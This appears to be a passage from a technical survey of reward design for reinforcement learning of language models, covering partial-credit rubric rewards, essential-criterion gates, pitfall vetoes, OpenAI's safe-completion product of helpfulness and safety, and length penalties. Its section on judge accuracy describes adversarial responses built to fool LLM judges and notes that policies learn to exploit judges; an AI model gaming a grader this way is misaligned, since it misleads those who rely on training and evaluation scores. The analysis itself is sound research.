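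Partial credit has a drawback too, because it can reinforce half-finished answers. Suppose a prompt has two constraints, and in a group of eight rollouts, one meets both, four meet only the first, and three meet neither. If each constraint is worth 0.5, the advantages are +1.89 for the complete response, +0.38 for each half-finished one and −1.13 for each that meets neither. Training then makes the half-finished responses more likely, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would discourage them as much as the other failures.

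*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested this choice by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on pairs of constraints from IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach them faster than giving 0.5 for each. But when one constraint started out much easier than the other, partial credit could teach both quickly, even in cases where the all-or-nothing reward failed. This is probably because the policy soon meets the easy constraint every time, so rewards then differ between rollouts only on the hard one. The experiment used far simpler rubrics than RIFL, but it suggests that neither reward is better in general.

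### Long rubrics and weak starting models

RIFL had a favorable starting point because Maverick already passed every criterion on about half of AdvancedIF before training. If its pass rate on the training prompts was similar, many groups would have contained both passes and failures.

Surge AI's own training set, ComplexConstraints, is much harder to pass in full. Its prompts have 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19, and Qwen3-4B initially met 57.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts. If the criteria were independent, about one response in 32,000 would pass all 19. Real criteria are correlated, but an all-or-nothing reward would still have given this model very little to learn from.

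Surge AI instead used the fraction of criteria passed as the reward. After training on about 900 examples, the model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, so a fractional reward can improve an all-or-nothing score. RIFL gained 6.7 points, but with a different starting model and different data. In a separate project on AI agents, Surge AI found that switching from pass-or-fail to per-criterion rewards raised the share of tasks with any learning signal from 16.8% to 82.7%. Surge AI sells this kind of data, and it doesn't report how a model trained with pass-or-fail rewards performed in either project.

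### The argument that partial credit reduces noise

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give two main arguments for partial credit. The first is that it allows more reward values. An all-or-nothing reward has two possible values, while a sum over seven pass-or-fail criteria has up to 128, or eight if the weights are equal. Early in training, when almost every response is flawed, the extra values let GRPO distinguish bad responses from nearly complete ones.

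The second concerns judge errors. Suppose the judge's score on each criterion includes independent random noise with variance $\tau^2$, and criterion $j$ has a share $\alpha_j$ of the total weight. The noise in the reward then has variance

$$\tau^2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2.$$

With ten equal weights, the variance of the error is $\tau^2/10$, so the typical error is about a third of that on a single criterion. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared across criteria don't average out.

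He and colleagues suggest that the fractional reward may instead be noisier, because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria. Averaging over more criteria reduces the noise, but it reduces the reward for meeting one more criterion by more. With ten criteria, that reward falls to a tenth.

All-or-nothing reward separates a perfect response from one that misses a single criterion slightly better than partial credit does when the judge is accurate, but worse when the judge is often wrong. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria and the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, independently. The difference in expected reward between the two responses is then 1.5 times the typical noise under all-or-nothing reward and 1.3 times under partial credit. If the judge gets 20% of verdicts wrong, the ratios are 0.3 and 0.5. All-or-nothing reward barely separates two responses that both miss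 many criteria.

Bhattarai and colleagues didn't test any of this in their experiment. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the judge also received the source passage. The policy's average reward on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a model fine-tuned on example answers.

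The experiment had one training run and no all-or-nothing baseline. The same judge scored training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what that judge scores highly. On GPQA Diamond, difficult multiple-choice science questions outside the training data, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. Each question has four options, so the starting score is about what guessing would give, and better handling of the answer format could account for part of the improvement.

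### Heart questions and the missing baseline

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, argue that GRPO needs rewards that vary within each group, which a binary reward rarely provides when rubrics are long. They trained Qwen3-14B on heart-related prompts with two rewards of their own. Let $s$ be the share of positive points earned and $\rho$ the share of negative points incurred. The *Hybrid* reward is

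$$r = \max(0,\ 15s - 4.5\rho) + 5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{every positive criterion met, no negative one triggered}].$$

It combines partial credit with an all-or-nothing bonus worth up to a quarter of the reward. The *Complexity* reward has no such bonus. It raises a penalized score to the power 1.2 and multiplies the result by a factor that grows with the number of criteria. That factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO's normalization cancels it.

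On 500 heart-related HealthBench questions, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.498 with Hybrid and 0.502 with Complexity. It reached 0.396 with Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum and 0.412 with their holistic rating. The gap is large, but it doesn't show whether partial credit works better than all-or-nothing rewards, because the weighted sum also gives partial credit.

Ahmadi and colleagues never trained a policy on a binary reward, but they used one to rescore 6,000 training responses, a group of six from each of 1,000 steps. Only 21 responses (0.35%) would have received any reward. Even if each of those were in a different group, 97.9% of groups would have had zero reward variance, so training from that starting point would almost certainly have stalled.

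The length of the rubrics, which have up to 25 criteria, may not be the only cause. Even a simple linear reward averaged 3.7 on a 20-point scale, and 38% of the responses earned nothing from it. The judge was told to treat each criterion as the "correct answer" and check whether the response's final answer matched it, a method better suited to quiz questions than to medical advice. A judge that followed these instructions literally would have failed many acceptable responses.

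A clinician also reviewed 56 answers from the Complexity policy. She rated 61% clinically acceptable and only one unsafe, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical input. Five answers missed an emergency referral, so there is still a reason to have a veto even when the shortage of signal is solved.

### Getting a signal from near misses

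Some methods try to keep the emphasis on complete success while giving partial credit for failures. *ScopeIF* (2026) counts the constraints that a response fully meets, adds the average of a graded score for those it fails, and divides by the total number of constraints. A response that meets $m$ of $n$ constraints gets at least $m/n$ but less than $(m+1)/n$. An answer slightly over the word limit earns more than one far over it, but near misses never add as much as fully meeting one more constraint. A response can still make up for failing one constraint by meeting another.

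*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) changes the instruction instead. It selects some of the failed responses, deletes the constraints they didn't meet from their prompts, and trains on the resulting pairs as successes. The hiking response would become a complete success once the header formatting constraint was removed from its prompt. This gives the policy complete successes to learn from even when it can't yet satisfy the full prompt. However, the replayed example can't teach it to underline the headers, so it still has to discover that behavior in its own rollouts.

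## Visual question answering: essential criteria before additional ones

RIFL could require every criterion because each was supposed to come from the user's instructions. Rubrics for questions about images cover both the answer, which is required, and the visual details and reasoning steps that support it, which are extras. An all-or-nothing reward would make the extras compulsory, while a sum would let them make up for a wrong answer. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues at Huawei published RLR3 (Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards), which labels each criterion ESSENTIAL or ADDITIONAL and gates only the essential ones.

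### When the reward drops to zero

Several frontier models each draft a rubric for a question, and a final step merges the drafts, keeping only criteria that most of them included. The instructions define essential criteria as those a response must meet to be sound. Additional criteria cover other facts in the image, background knowledge and intermediate steps. If a trustworthy reference answer exists, the drafting model must check that the answer meets every essential criterion, which guards against gates that would wrongly reject good responses.

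Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$ of 1, 2 or 3 and gets a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

The content mask $m_{\text{content}}$ is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion (a score below 0.5) or only partly meets two (scores of at least 0.5 but below 1). Otherwise it is 1. The format mask $m_{\text{format}}$ is 0 if the text falls into a repetition loop or mixes languages. A response that exceeds the length limit also gets zero.

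Suppose a question includes a diagram of a coal-fired power plant and asks which part makes the steam and how the steam produces electricity. The table shows how three responses score on an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the boiler | Essential | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Explains that steam turns a turbine, which drives a generator | Essential | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
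| Describes the cooling system | Additional | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says where the smoke leaves | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| **Reward** | | | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

B names the wrong part, and C is vague about both halves of the question. If these three responses formed a GRPO group, the weighted sum would give A an advantage of −1.41 and B and C +0.71 each, while the gate would reverse all three signs.

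The rule on partly met criteria is harsh on C, which gets a reward of 0 without failing any criterion outright. If C had named the boiler clearly, its reward would have been 7.5. But when a rubric has only one essential criterion, an answer that partly meets it always passes.

Essential criteria also count towards the sum, so any response that passes the gate earns more than one that fails it.

### Rescaling scores within a group

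Some criteria have finely graded scores. For example, if a response has to transcribe text from an image, the score is the similarity between its transcription and the correct text. A transcription with one mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9, so the difference hardly affects the reward.

Before applying the gate, RLR3 therefore stretches the scores on each criterion across the group. Let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be the group's lowest and highest scores on a criterion. Unless they are equal, a score $s$ becomes

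$$\tilde{s} = \ell + (u-\ell)\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

The lower end $\ell$ is 0 if the worst score is below a threshold $\tau$, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end $u$ is 1 if the best score is above $\tau$, and 0.5 otherwise. The paper gives no value for $\tau$, but 0.5 would be a natural choice, because it leaves scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. With $\tau = 0.5$, the results for three small groups would be as follows.

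| Group | Original scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| All above the threshold | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.78, 1.00 |
| All below the threshold | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.00, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.40, 0.65, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.42, 1.00 |

The upper limit of 0.5 in the second row prevents the scores of a group that fails as a whole from being stretched to full credit. But the gate treats 0.5 as partly met, so the best of the three failing responses can still pass if it fully meets the other essential criteria. The policy can then learn from a group in which a gate on the original scores would have given every response zero.

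This doesn't help with exact answers. If every response picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, all the scores stay at 0.

Rescaling also makes passing the gate depend on the other responses in the group. In the mixed group, the response with 0.65 falls to 0.42 and fails, although its original score was above the threshold. In the first group, only the best transcription counts as fully correct. If a rubric has two essential transcription criteria, a response slightly behind the best on both gets zero, even if each transcription is 98% right. Without rescaling, though, the best response would also get zero if it had one small mistake in each transcription, because neither score would be exactly 1.

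### Removing examples the model already gets right

To remove prompts where the gate would make no difference, Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt from the untrained model. They kept the prompt only if at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion. The filter removed much of the data:

| Dataset | Examples before filtering | Examples kept | Share kept | Average rubric score before and after |
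|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 38,870 | 9,551 | 25% | 0.82, 0.42 |
| OpenMMR | 74,145 | 26,070 | 35% | 0.74, 0.36 |
| DeepVision | 92,491 | 55,550 | 60% | 0.47, 0.31 |

A looser filter that also counted failures on additional criteria would have kept 16,444 ViRL examples. The stricter filter excludes about 6,900 of these, even though the policy could still have learned from them to meet the additional criteria.

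The filter keeps a prompt even when all eight responses fail. If the essential criterion has an exact answer, such a prompt gives no learning signal until the policy happens to answer correctly. The filter also uses the untrained model's responses, so some prompts stop being useful as the policy improves.

Yu and colleagues also rewrote many multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which reduced the multiple-choice share of ViRL from 31.8% to 8.8% before filtering. With four options, a random guess would pass a gate on the final answer a quarter of the time.

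### Fifteen benchmarks and no test of the gate

The policy was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes images and text. Yu and colleagues trained it on each dataset with RLR3 and with an ordinary verifiable reward, which checks only the final answer. Before this training, it averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks of visual mathematics, counting, document reading and general questions about images.

| Training data | Verifiable reward | RLR3 | Benchmarks where RLR3 scored higher |
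|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 10 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 12 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 9 |

RLR3's largest single gain was 7 points, on We-Math after training on OpenMMR. It also had losses, including one of 3.6 points against the verifiable reward on DynaMath, another mathematics benchmark, after training on DeepVision.

The paper's text says that OpenMMR shows the smallest margin and suggests that its many visual puzzles are the reason. But in the results, OpenMMR has the largest margin and DeepVision the smallest. Elsewhere the paper describes DeepVision as the dataset with visual puzzles, so the explanation probably refers to the wrong dataset.

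Each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by its average on the same 15 benchmarks. This probably makes both methods look slightly better than they are. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a one- or two-point margin is noise. The margin favors the same method across three datasets, which is somewhat reassuring.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report separate tests of the gate, the rescaling or the filter. The only ablation changes the judge. RLR3 also differs from the baseline in using a rubric, which could explain the gain even without the gate. When all eight rollouts have the right final answer, a verifiable reward gives them the same score, but the additional criteria can still separate them. A plain weighted sum of the criteria could do this too. This additional signal might also explain why RLR3 kept improving for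 longer on many benchmarks while the baseline levelled off or declined.

The same team did test the rule in an earlier paper, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). They used it to choose examples for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The better response could have at most one partly met essential criterion and no failed ones. The worse response had to have at least one failure or two partly met criteria. The weighted sum also had to favor the better response by a minimum margin.

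Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 61.0 on the company's own benchmark with this rule and 58.4 without it, the largest drop among the five changes tested. The rule therefore seems useful for selecting training pairs. But DPO leaves out pairs that don't qualify, so the result doesn't show whether giving those responses zero reward in GRPO would help. The full rule also excludes pairs whose better response has repetition loops or mixed languages, and the paper doesn't report whether the comparison run still excluded them.

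### What ordinary accuracy hides about the judge

RLR3 scores a criterion in one of two ways. If the criterion concerns a value that code can check, such as a number, a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts that value from the response and code compares it with the target. The model isn't given the target during extraction, so it can't copy it. For other criteria, the same model compares the response with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The model is never given the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit the response with that answer.

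After training for this task, the model labeled 95.0% of criteria correctly. It got every criterion right for 87.3% of responses, up from 51.9% before training. With about three criteria per response, that figure would be 85% if mistakes were independent, so the errors seem fairly evenly spread. The correct labels were decided by a vote among frontier models, not by people.

Yu and colleagues also tested 1,000 deliberately bad responses. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some gave a plausible but wrong answer, and some used tricks the team found by searching for ways to fool the judge. The remaining quarter were off-topic, and the default set-up accepted only 1.5% of criteria on those. The table gives the percentage of false passes for the other three groups and the accuracy on ordinary responses.

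| Set-up | Ordinary accuracy | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Judge can see the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Unlimited exposure, including target values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| Judge decides everything, without code | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changes between the rows and is highest for the version without code, which is more easily fooled. A designer who looked only at this accuracy could choose the worse set-up for training. In RLR3, a false pass on an essential criterion can also open the gate for the rest of the score (a later section works out the effects of such mistakes).

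In one adversarial example, the question asks for the cheapest book in a price list. The response contains integrals and mentions eigenvalues but never names a book as the answer. A judge gave it full credit, but the extractor found no final answer, so the code gave it zero.

Adversarial responses can still fool code checks, which had a false-pass rate of 21.4% on them, compared with 13.7% for criteria scored by the judge. When an exact-match check falsely passes a response, the extractor has supplied the right value even though, according to the labels, the response didn't state it. The adversarial test also covers only three kinds of trick, while a policy in training can find others and will repeat whatever earns a reward.

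### V-Rubrics puts the veto on mistakes

RLR3 vetoes a response that fails an essential criterion. Its weights can't be negative, so a response that meets every essential criterion but also describes an object that isn't in the image loses no reward unless a criterion covers that error. *V-Rubrics*, published in August 2026, applies the veto to mistakes instead.

For each question, Gemini 3 Pro receives the image and a reference answer and writes roughly seven criteria, each labeled ESSENTIAL, IMPORTANT, OPTIONAL or PITFALL. A pitfall is a common mistake or hallucination that the response should avoid, such as reading the value of the wrong bar in a chart. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. It receives only the response and the criterion, so the criterion has to state the relevant facts about the image.

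Let $R_{\text{ans}}$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\rho_j$ be the share of the total positive weight that belongs to criterion $j$. The paper describes the veto in words and leaves it out of the printed formula. With $v = 1$ for a confirmed pitfall violation and $v = 0$ otherwise, the reward is

$$R = (1-v)\Big(0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\sum_j \rho_j s_j\Big),$$

apart from a separate check of the format. A response with the right answer and 60% of the rubric credit earns 0.8, or zero if it falls into a pitfall. A response with the wrong answer that meets every positive criterion still earns 0.5.

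Essential criteria don't act as gates here. The instructions to Gemini describe a response that violates one as "functionally useless", but missing an essential criterion with a third of the positive weight lowers the reward by only 0.17. A pitfall violation, by contrast, cancels the rest of the reward, although the printed instructions don't mention this and Gemini gives pitfalls weights of only −1 or −2, compared with up to 5 for positive criteria. The formula doesn't use these negative weights, so a minor pitfall has the same effect as a serious one.

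To guard against accidental vetoes, the pitfall doesn't count as violated if the call to the judge fails or the judge's reply is unreadable.

The main version of the method computes the advantage by standardizing the scores for the final answer and each positive criterion separately within the group, then adding the results, rather than using this single reward. For each criterion, the judge quotes the sentence that supports its verdict, and the advantage for that criterion applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence.

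The paper doesn't specify where the veto applies in this calculation. If the code sets the component scores to zero before standardizing them, a vetoed response usually gets a negative advantage, because other responses scored higher. If it instead sets the advantages to zero after standardization, training neither encourages nor discourages the response, so the veto would be much weaker.

The experiments started with Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on 874,000 examples. GRPO then used about 50,000 questions with 12 rollouts each. The dataset excludes questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly in all eight attempts, but for 36% of the remaining questions, none of the eight attempts was correct. A gate on the final answer would have produced many zero-variance groups on these questions. *V-Rubrics* can still learn from them through the positive criteria, as long as some rollouts avoid the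 pitfalls.

| Training | General and knowledge benchmarks | Visual mathematics, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| GRPO with rubrics | 68.04 | 62.45 |

The rubrics added 1.79 points in the first group and 0.51 in the second. Most of the gain came from academic questions in MMMU and MMMU-Pro, while the answer-only reward scored 2.8 points higher on MathVerse. A single reward for the whole response, combining the answer and the rubric, scored 67.74 on the first group, so treating the criteria separately accounts for at most 0.30 points of the gain.

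*V-Rubrics* has no run without the veto and doesn't report how often a violation triggered it. Even the overall comparison with the answer-only reward is hard to interpret, because the paper lists one random seed and different batch sizes for the two runs. The answer-only run used mini-batches of 96 examples instead of 192, so it updated the policy twice as often in each pass through the data.

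## Safety training: multiplying helpfulness by a safety score

In *V-Rubrics*, a pitfall is either present or absent, and a single one cancels the whole reward. But harmful content comes in degrees, and a broad description of how car thieves work is less dangerous than step-by-step instructions for stealing a particular car. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI accounted for this in training GPT-5 by multiplying a helpfulness score by a graded safety score, which makes the reward a soft gate rather than a pass-or-fail switch.

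### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI had trained earlier models, including o3, to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 answers the first in full, which reads like an engineering exercise, but refuses the second, which sounds slightly more suspicious. They class the first prompt as *dual-use*, meaning that it seems legitimate but the answer could also serve a harmful purpose, and the second as malicious.

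*Safe-completion* training judges the response instead. Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, and each gives a score between 0 and 1:

- **Safety ($s$)** measures how well the response follows OpenAI's content policy for that type of request. Full compliance scores 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between.
- **Helpfulness ($h$)** covers two kinds of help. *Direct helpfulness* is the degree to which the response does what the user asked. *Indirect helpfulness* is how well it supports the user's wellbeing and goals in other ways, such as by suggesting safe alternatives or explaining a refusal. Doing well on either kind is enough for a high score.

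The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

The table applies this rule to invented scores for three possible answers to a dual-use question. The last two columns show the rewards from the same scores under an equal-weight average and under a hard gate that requires a safety score of at least 0.5.

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Average | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0 |
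| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The partial answer gets the highest reward under the product because neither of its scores is low. It also gets the highest reward under the average, but the bare refusal gets over two thirds as much. Under the product, the refusal gets only a sixth as much, so a policy that refuses everything gives up most of the available reward.

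GPT-5 gives a partial answer to the firework question. It declines to give the numbers, refers the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers to draft a checklist for vendors. Training that rewards only the correct choice between complying and refusing has no obvious way to score such an answer.

Indirect helpfulness matters most for requests that no safe response can fulfil. If only direct helpfulness counted, every safe response to them would score close to 0, about the same as a severe violation. Counting alternatives and explanations gives the policy an incentive to refuse these requests and to make its refusals helpful.

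### How a product differs from a hard gate

The effect of a small change in either score depends on the other score:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial h} = s, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial s} = h.$$

Raising the full answer's helpfulness by 0.1 would add only 0.01 to its reward, while raising its safety by 0.1 would add 0.09. For the bare refusal, raising helpfulness by 0.1 would add 0.1, while lowering safety by 0.1 would subtract only 0.01. Multiplying the two scores therefore encourages the model to make unsafe answers safer and unhelpful ones more helpful.

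Under the hard gate in the table, raising the full answer's safety score from 0.1 to 0.2 earns no credit, because the answer still fails. If the safety score could only be 0 or 1, the two rules would be identical, and the hard-gate gradient derived earlier would apply.

Because the safety score is graded, the product can also rank failures. Suppose a group contains four rollouts that all break the policy:

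| Rollout | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Advantage | Advantage under the hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | +1.57 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | +0.12 | 0 |

The hard gate gives this group no learning signal. The product moves the model towards milder violations, which may eventually lead it to safe answers. But it also gives a higher reward to the more helpful response at each level of safety, so it most strongly reinforces a detailed answer that still breaks the safety policy. Failures get the same reward regardless of helpfulness only when their safety score is exactly 0. The product therefore still acts as a full veto on the violations that OpenAI considers severe or definite.

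For less severe violations, extra helpfulness can make up for lost safety. A response with $s = 0.5$ and $h = 0.9$ receives a reward of 0.45, more than a fully safe response with a helpfulness of 0.4.

This trade is limited because $h$ can't exceed 1, so a response's reward can't exceed its safety score. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 beats every response with a safety score below 0.6. But if the best safe response is a bare refusal worth 0.1, a very helpful answer with a safety score of 0.2 will beat it. Multiplying the scores therefore gives the least protection when the safe responses are least helpful, which is another reason to reward helpful refusals.

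Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but the formula is looser than that. (A later section covers methods that treat safety as a constraint.) A designer could make the product stricter by raising the safety score to a power:

$$r = h \cdot s^k.$$

Suppose the safety model is lenient and gives the full answer a score of 0.7. With $k = 1$, that answer's reward is 0.63, which is higher than the safe partial answer's. With $k = 3$, its reward drops to 0.31, which is lower than the partial answer's. As $k$ grows, the reward for any answer with a less than perfect safety score approaches zero.

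*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), which also trains towards a product of safety and helpfulness, reports a case where higher helpfulness outweighs lower safety. In its language-learning tests, one model averaged 0.990 on safety and 3.99 on helpfulness, while another, trained with a different algorithm, averaged 0.825 and 4.71. The score that multiplies the two was higher for the second model, at 3.88 compared with 3.65. Because the training algorithms differ, this doesn't show that the product caused the drop in safety, only that the combined score can rise when safety falls.

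### What OpenAI tested

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example responses of three kinds: direct answers, partial answers that stay general, and refusals that offer an alternative. A judge model removes examples with unsafe answers. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the product reward.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a set-up similar to o4-mini's, with the same architecture, the same non-safety training data, and the same amount of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

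The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Each tested model answered every prompt four times. A model sorted the prompts by intent (benign, dual-use or malicious). Graders labeled each response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

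The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts mostly reflects better refusals and doesn't mean that the model gave more help with the harmful requests. The indirect helpfulness scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a response that educates the user about safety, and 3 to one that offers useful alternatives.

The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe responses, so the two models' averages can cover different prompts. If one model answers a difficult dual-use question safely and the other doesn't, the question counts towards only the first model's average.

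In a separate test, human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five of them judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

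The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of responses with the worst safety rating fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. These results are useful because the reviewers used their own judgment rather than the policy that shaped the training reward. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

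### Milder failures

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair showed a similar shift, while safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

A graded safety score should encourage this, since a minor violation earns more than a severe one. Grading may also have a drawback, because in the controlled pair the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures are probably of low severity. Partial credit for borderline answers could produce this pattern of more minor violations and fewer severe ones.

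But the first training stage could also produce it, because its examples teach the model to give general guidance where it would once have refused. The controlled comparison changes both the examples and the reward, and it doesn't compare the product with a weighted sum or a threshold on the same two scores. The results support safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from multiplying the scores.

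*SafeSearch* (2025), which trains search agents, instead uses something closer to a hard gate on its safety prompts. An unsafe answer gets a negative score, and a safe one gets a score for helpfulness. If helpfulness can't be negative, even a bare refusal scores higher than an unsafe answer. *SafeSearch* adds a separate reward for safe search queries, because an agent's searches can also create risks.

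*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a weighted sum to train models that can ask a clarifying question before answering a risky request about an image. Its pass-or-fail safety term is meant to outweigh the terms for helpfulness and for asking fewer questions. Even a useless refusal gets the full safety term, so the sum also includes a penalty for refusing harmless requests. A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety doesn't need this penalty, because a useless refusal already gets a very low score.

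### Safe completions in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that all the GPT-5 models use safe-completions. The faster non-reasoning model, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about violent and non-violent illegal activity, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although a manual review found that the violations in the second category were of low severity. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so this comparison can't show whether the reward caused any of these changes.

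By 2026, the term "safe completion" was also the name of a measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how often responses are "not_unsafe" under the heading "Disallowed Content". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the heading "Safe Completions" and reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break the policy. It also applies the measure to AI agents and to users under 18.

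That rate covers only the safety part of the original reward. OpenAI reports helpfulness on legitimate requests separately and says that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both safety and helpfulness. The section on safe completions describes test results, not the training reward, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

### A product against a threshold, for length

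*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared a product with a threshold gate, but the gate controlled a penalty for length. The paper's method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), addresses reinforcement learning's tendency to make answers longer without making them much better.

A common remedy subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. The policy can then gain reward by writing less, even if its answers get worse. In their experiments, subtracting a penalty reduced the quality reward at every strength they tried. GR³ multiplies instead. If $R$ is the quality reward, $\ell$ the response's length and $\bar\ell$ the average length in its group, the new reward is

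$$\hat R = R \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for mathematics and code, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer with $R = 0$ gets zero reward at any length.

On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 60.1 with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. In chat training, GR³ raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 90.6 and doubled the length.

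Li and colleagues explain the advantage of multiplying by splitting the reward's distance from the group mean into three terms:

$$RS - \mathbb{E}[RS] = R\,(S-\mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R-\mu_R) - \text{Cov}(R,S),$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group means. The first term multiplies the length signal by the response's own quality, so length matters more for good responses. With an additive penalty, the length signal has a fixed weight.

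They conclude that length control stays weak while rewards are low. That holds when the responses in a group differ in quality, but not when they are all equally poor. If every response has $R = 0.2$, GRPO cancels the shared factor, as it does when a whole group fails a gate that only scales rewards down, so the length signal is as strong as if every response had $R = 0.9$. Likewise, if all the responses in a group have the same borderline safety score, GRPO cancels that score from the safety product and trains on their helpfulness at full strength.

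### Where the threshold fails

The alternative to multiplying is a gate that applies the length penalty only to good answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, both methods give the same result. If $S = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.25, so a correct answer earns $1 \times 0.75 = 0.75$ under the product and $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ under the gate. A wrong answer earns 0 under both.

For chat, a reward model gives quality scores anywhere between 0 and 1, so the gate needs a threshold. With every threshold Li and colleagues tried, the policy earned less quality reward than under ordinary GRPO, and its responses became shorter than the untrained model's typical responses. Multiplying the rewards instead of gating them matched ordinary GRPO on quality while keeping length under control. They report this comparison as training curves, without benchmark scores for the threshold versions.

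They blame the sudden change at the threshold. This change could cause harm if, for example, the threshold is 0.55 and two responses of the same length have quality scores of 0.5 and 0.6.

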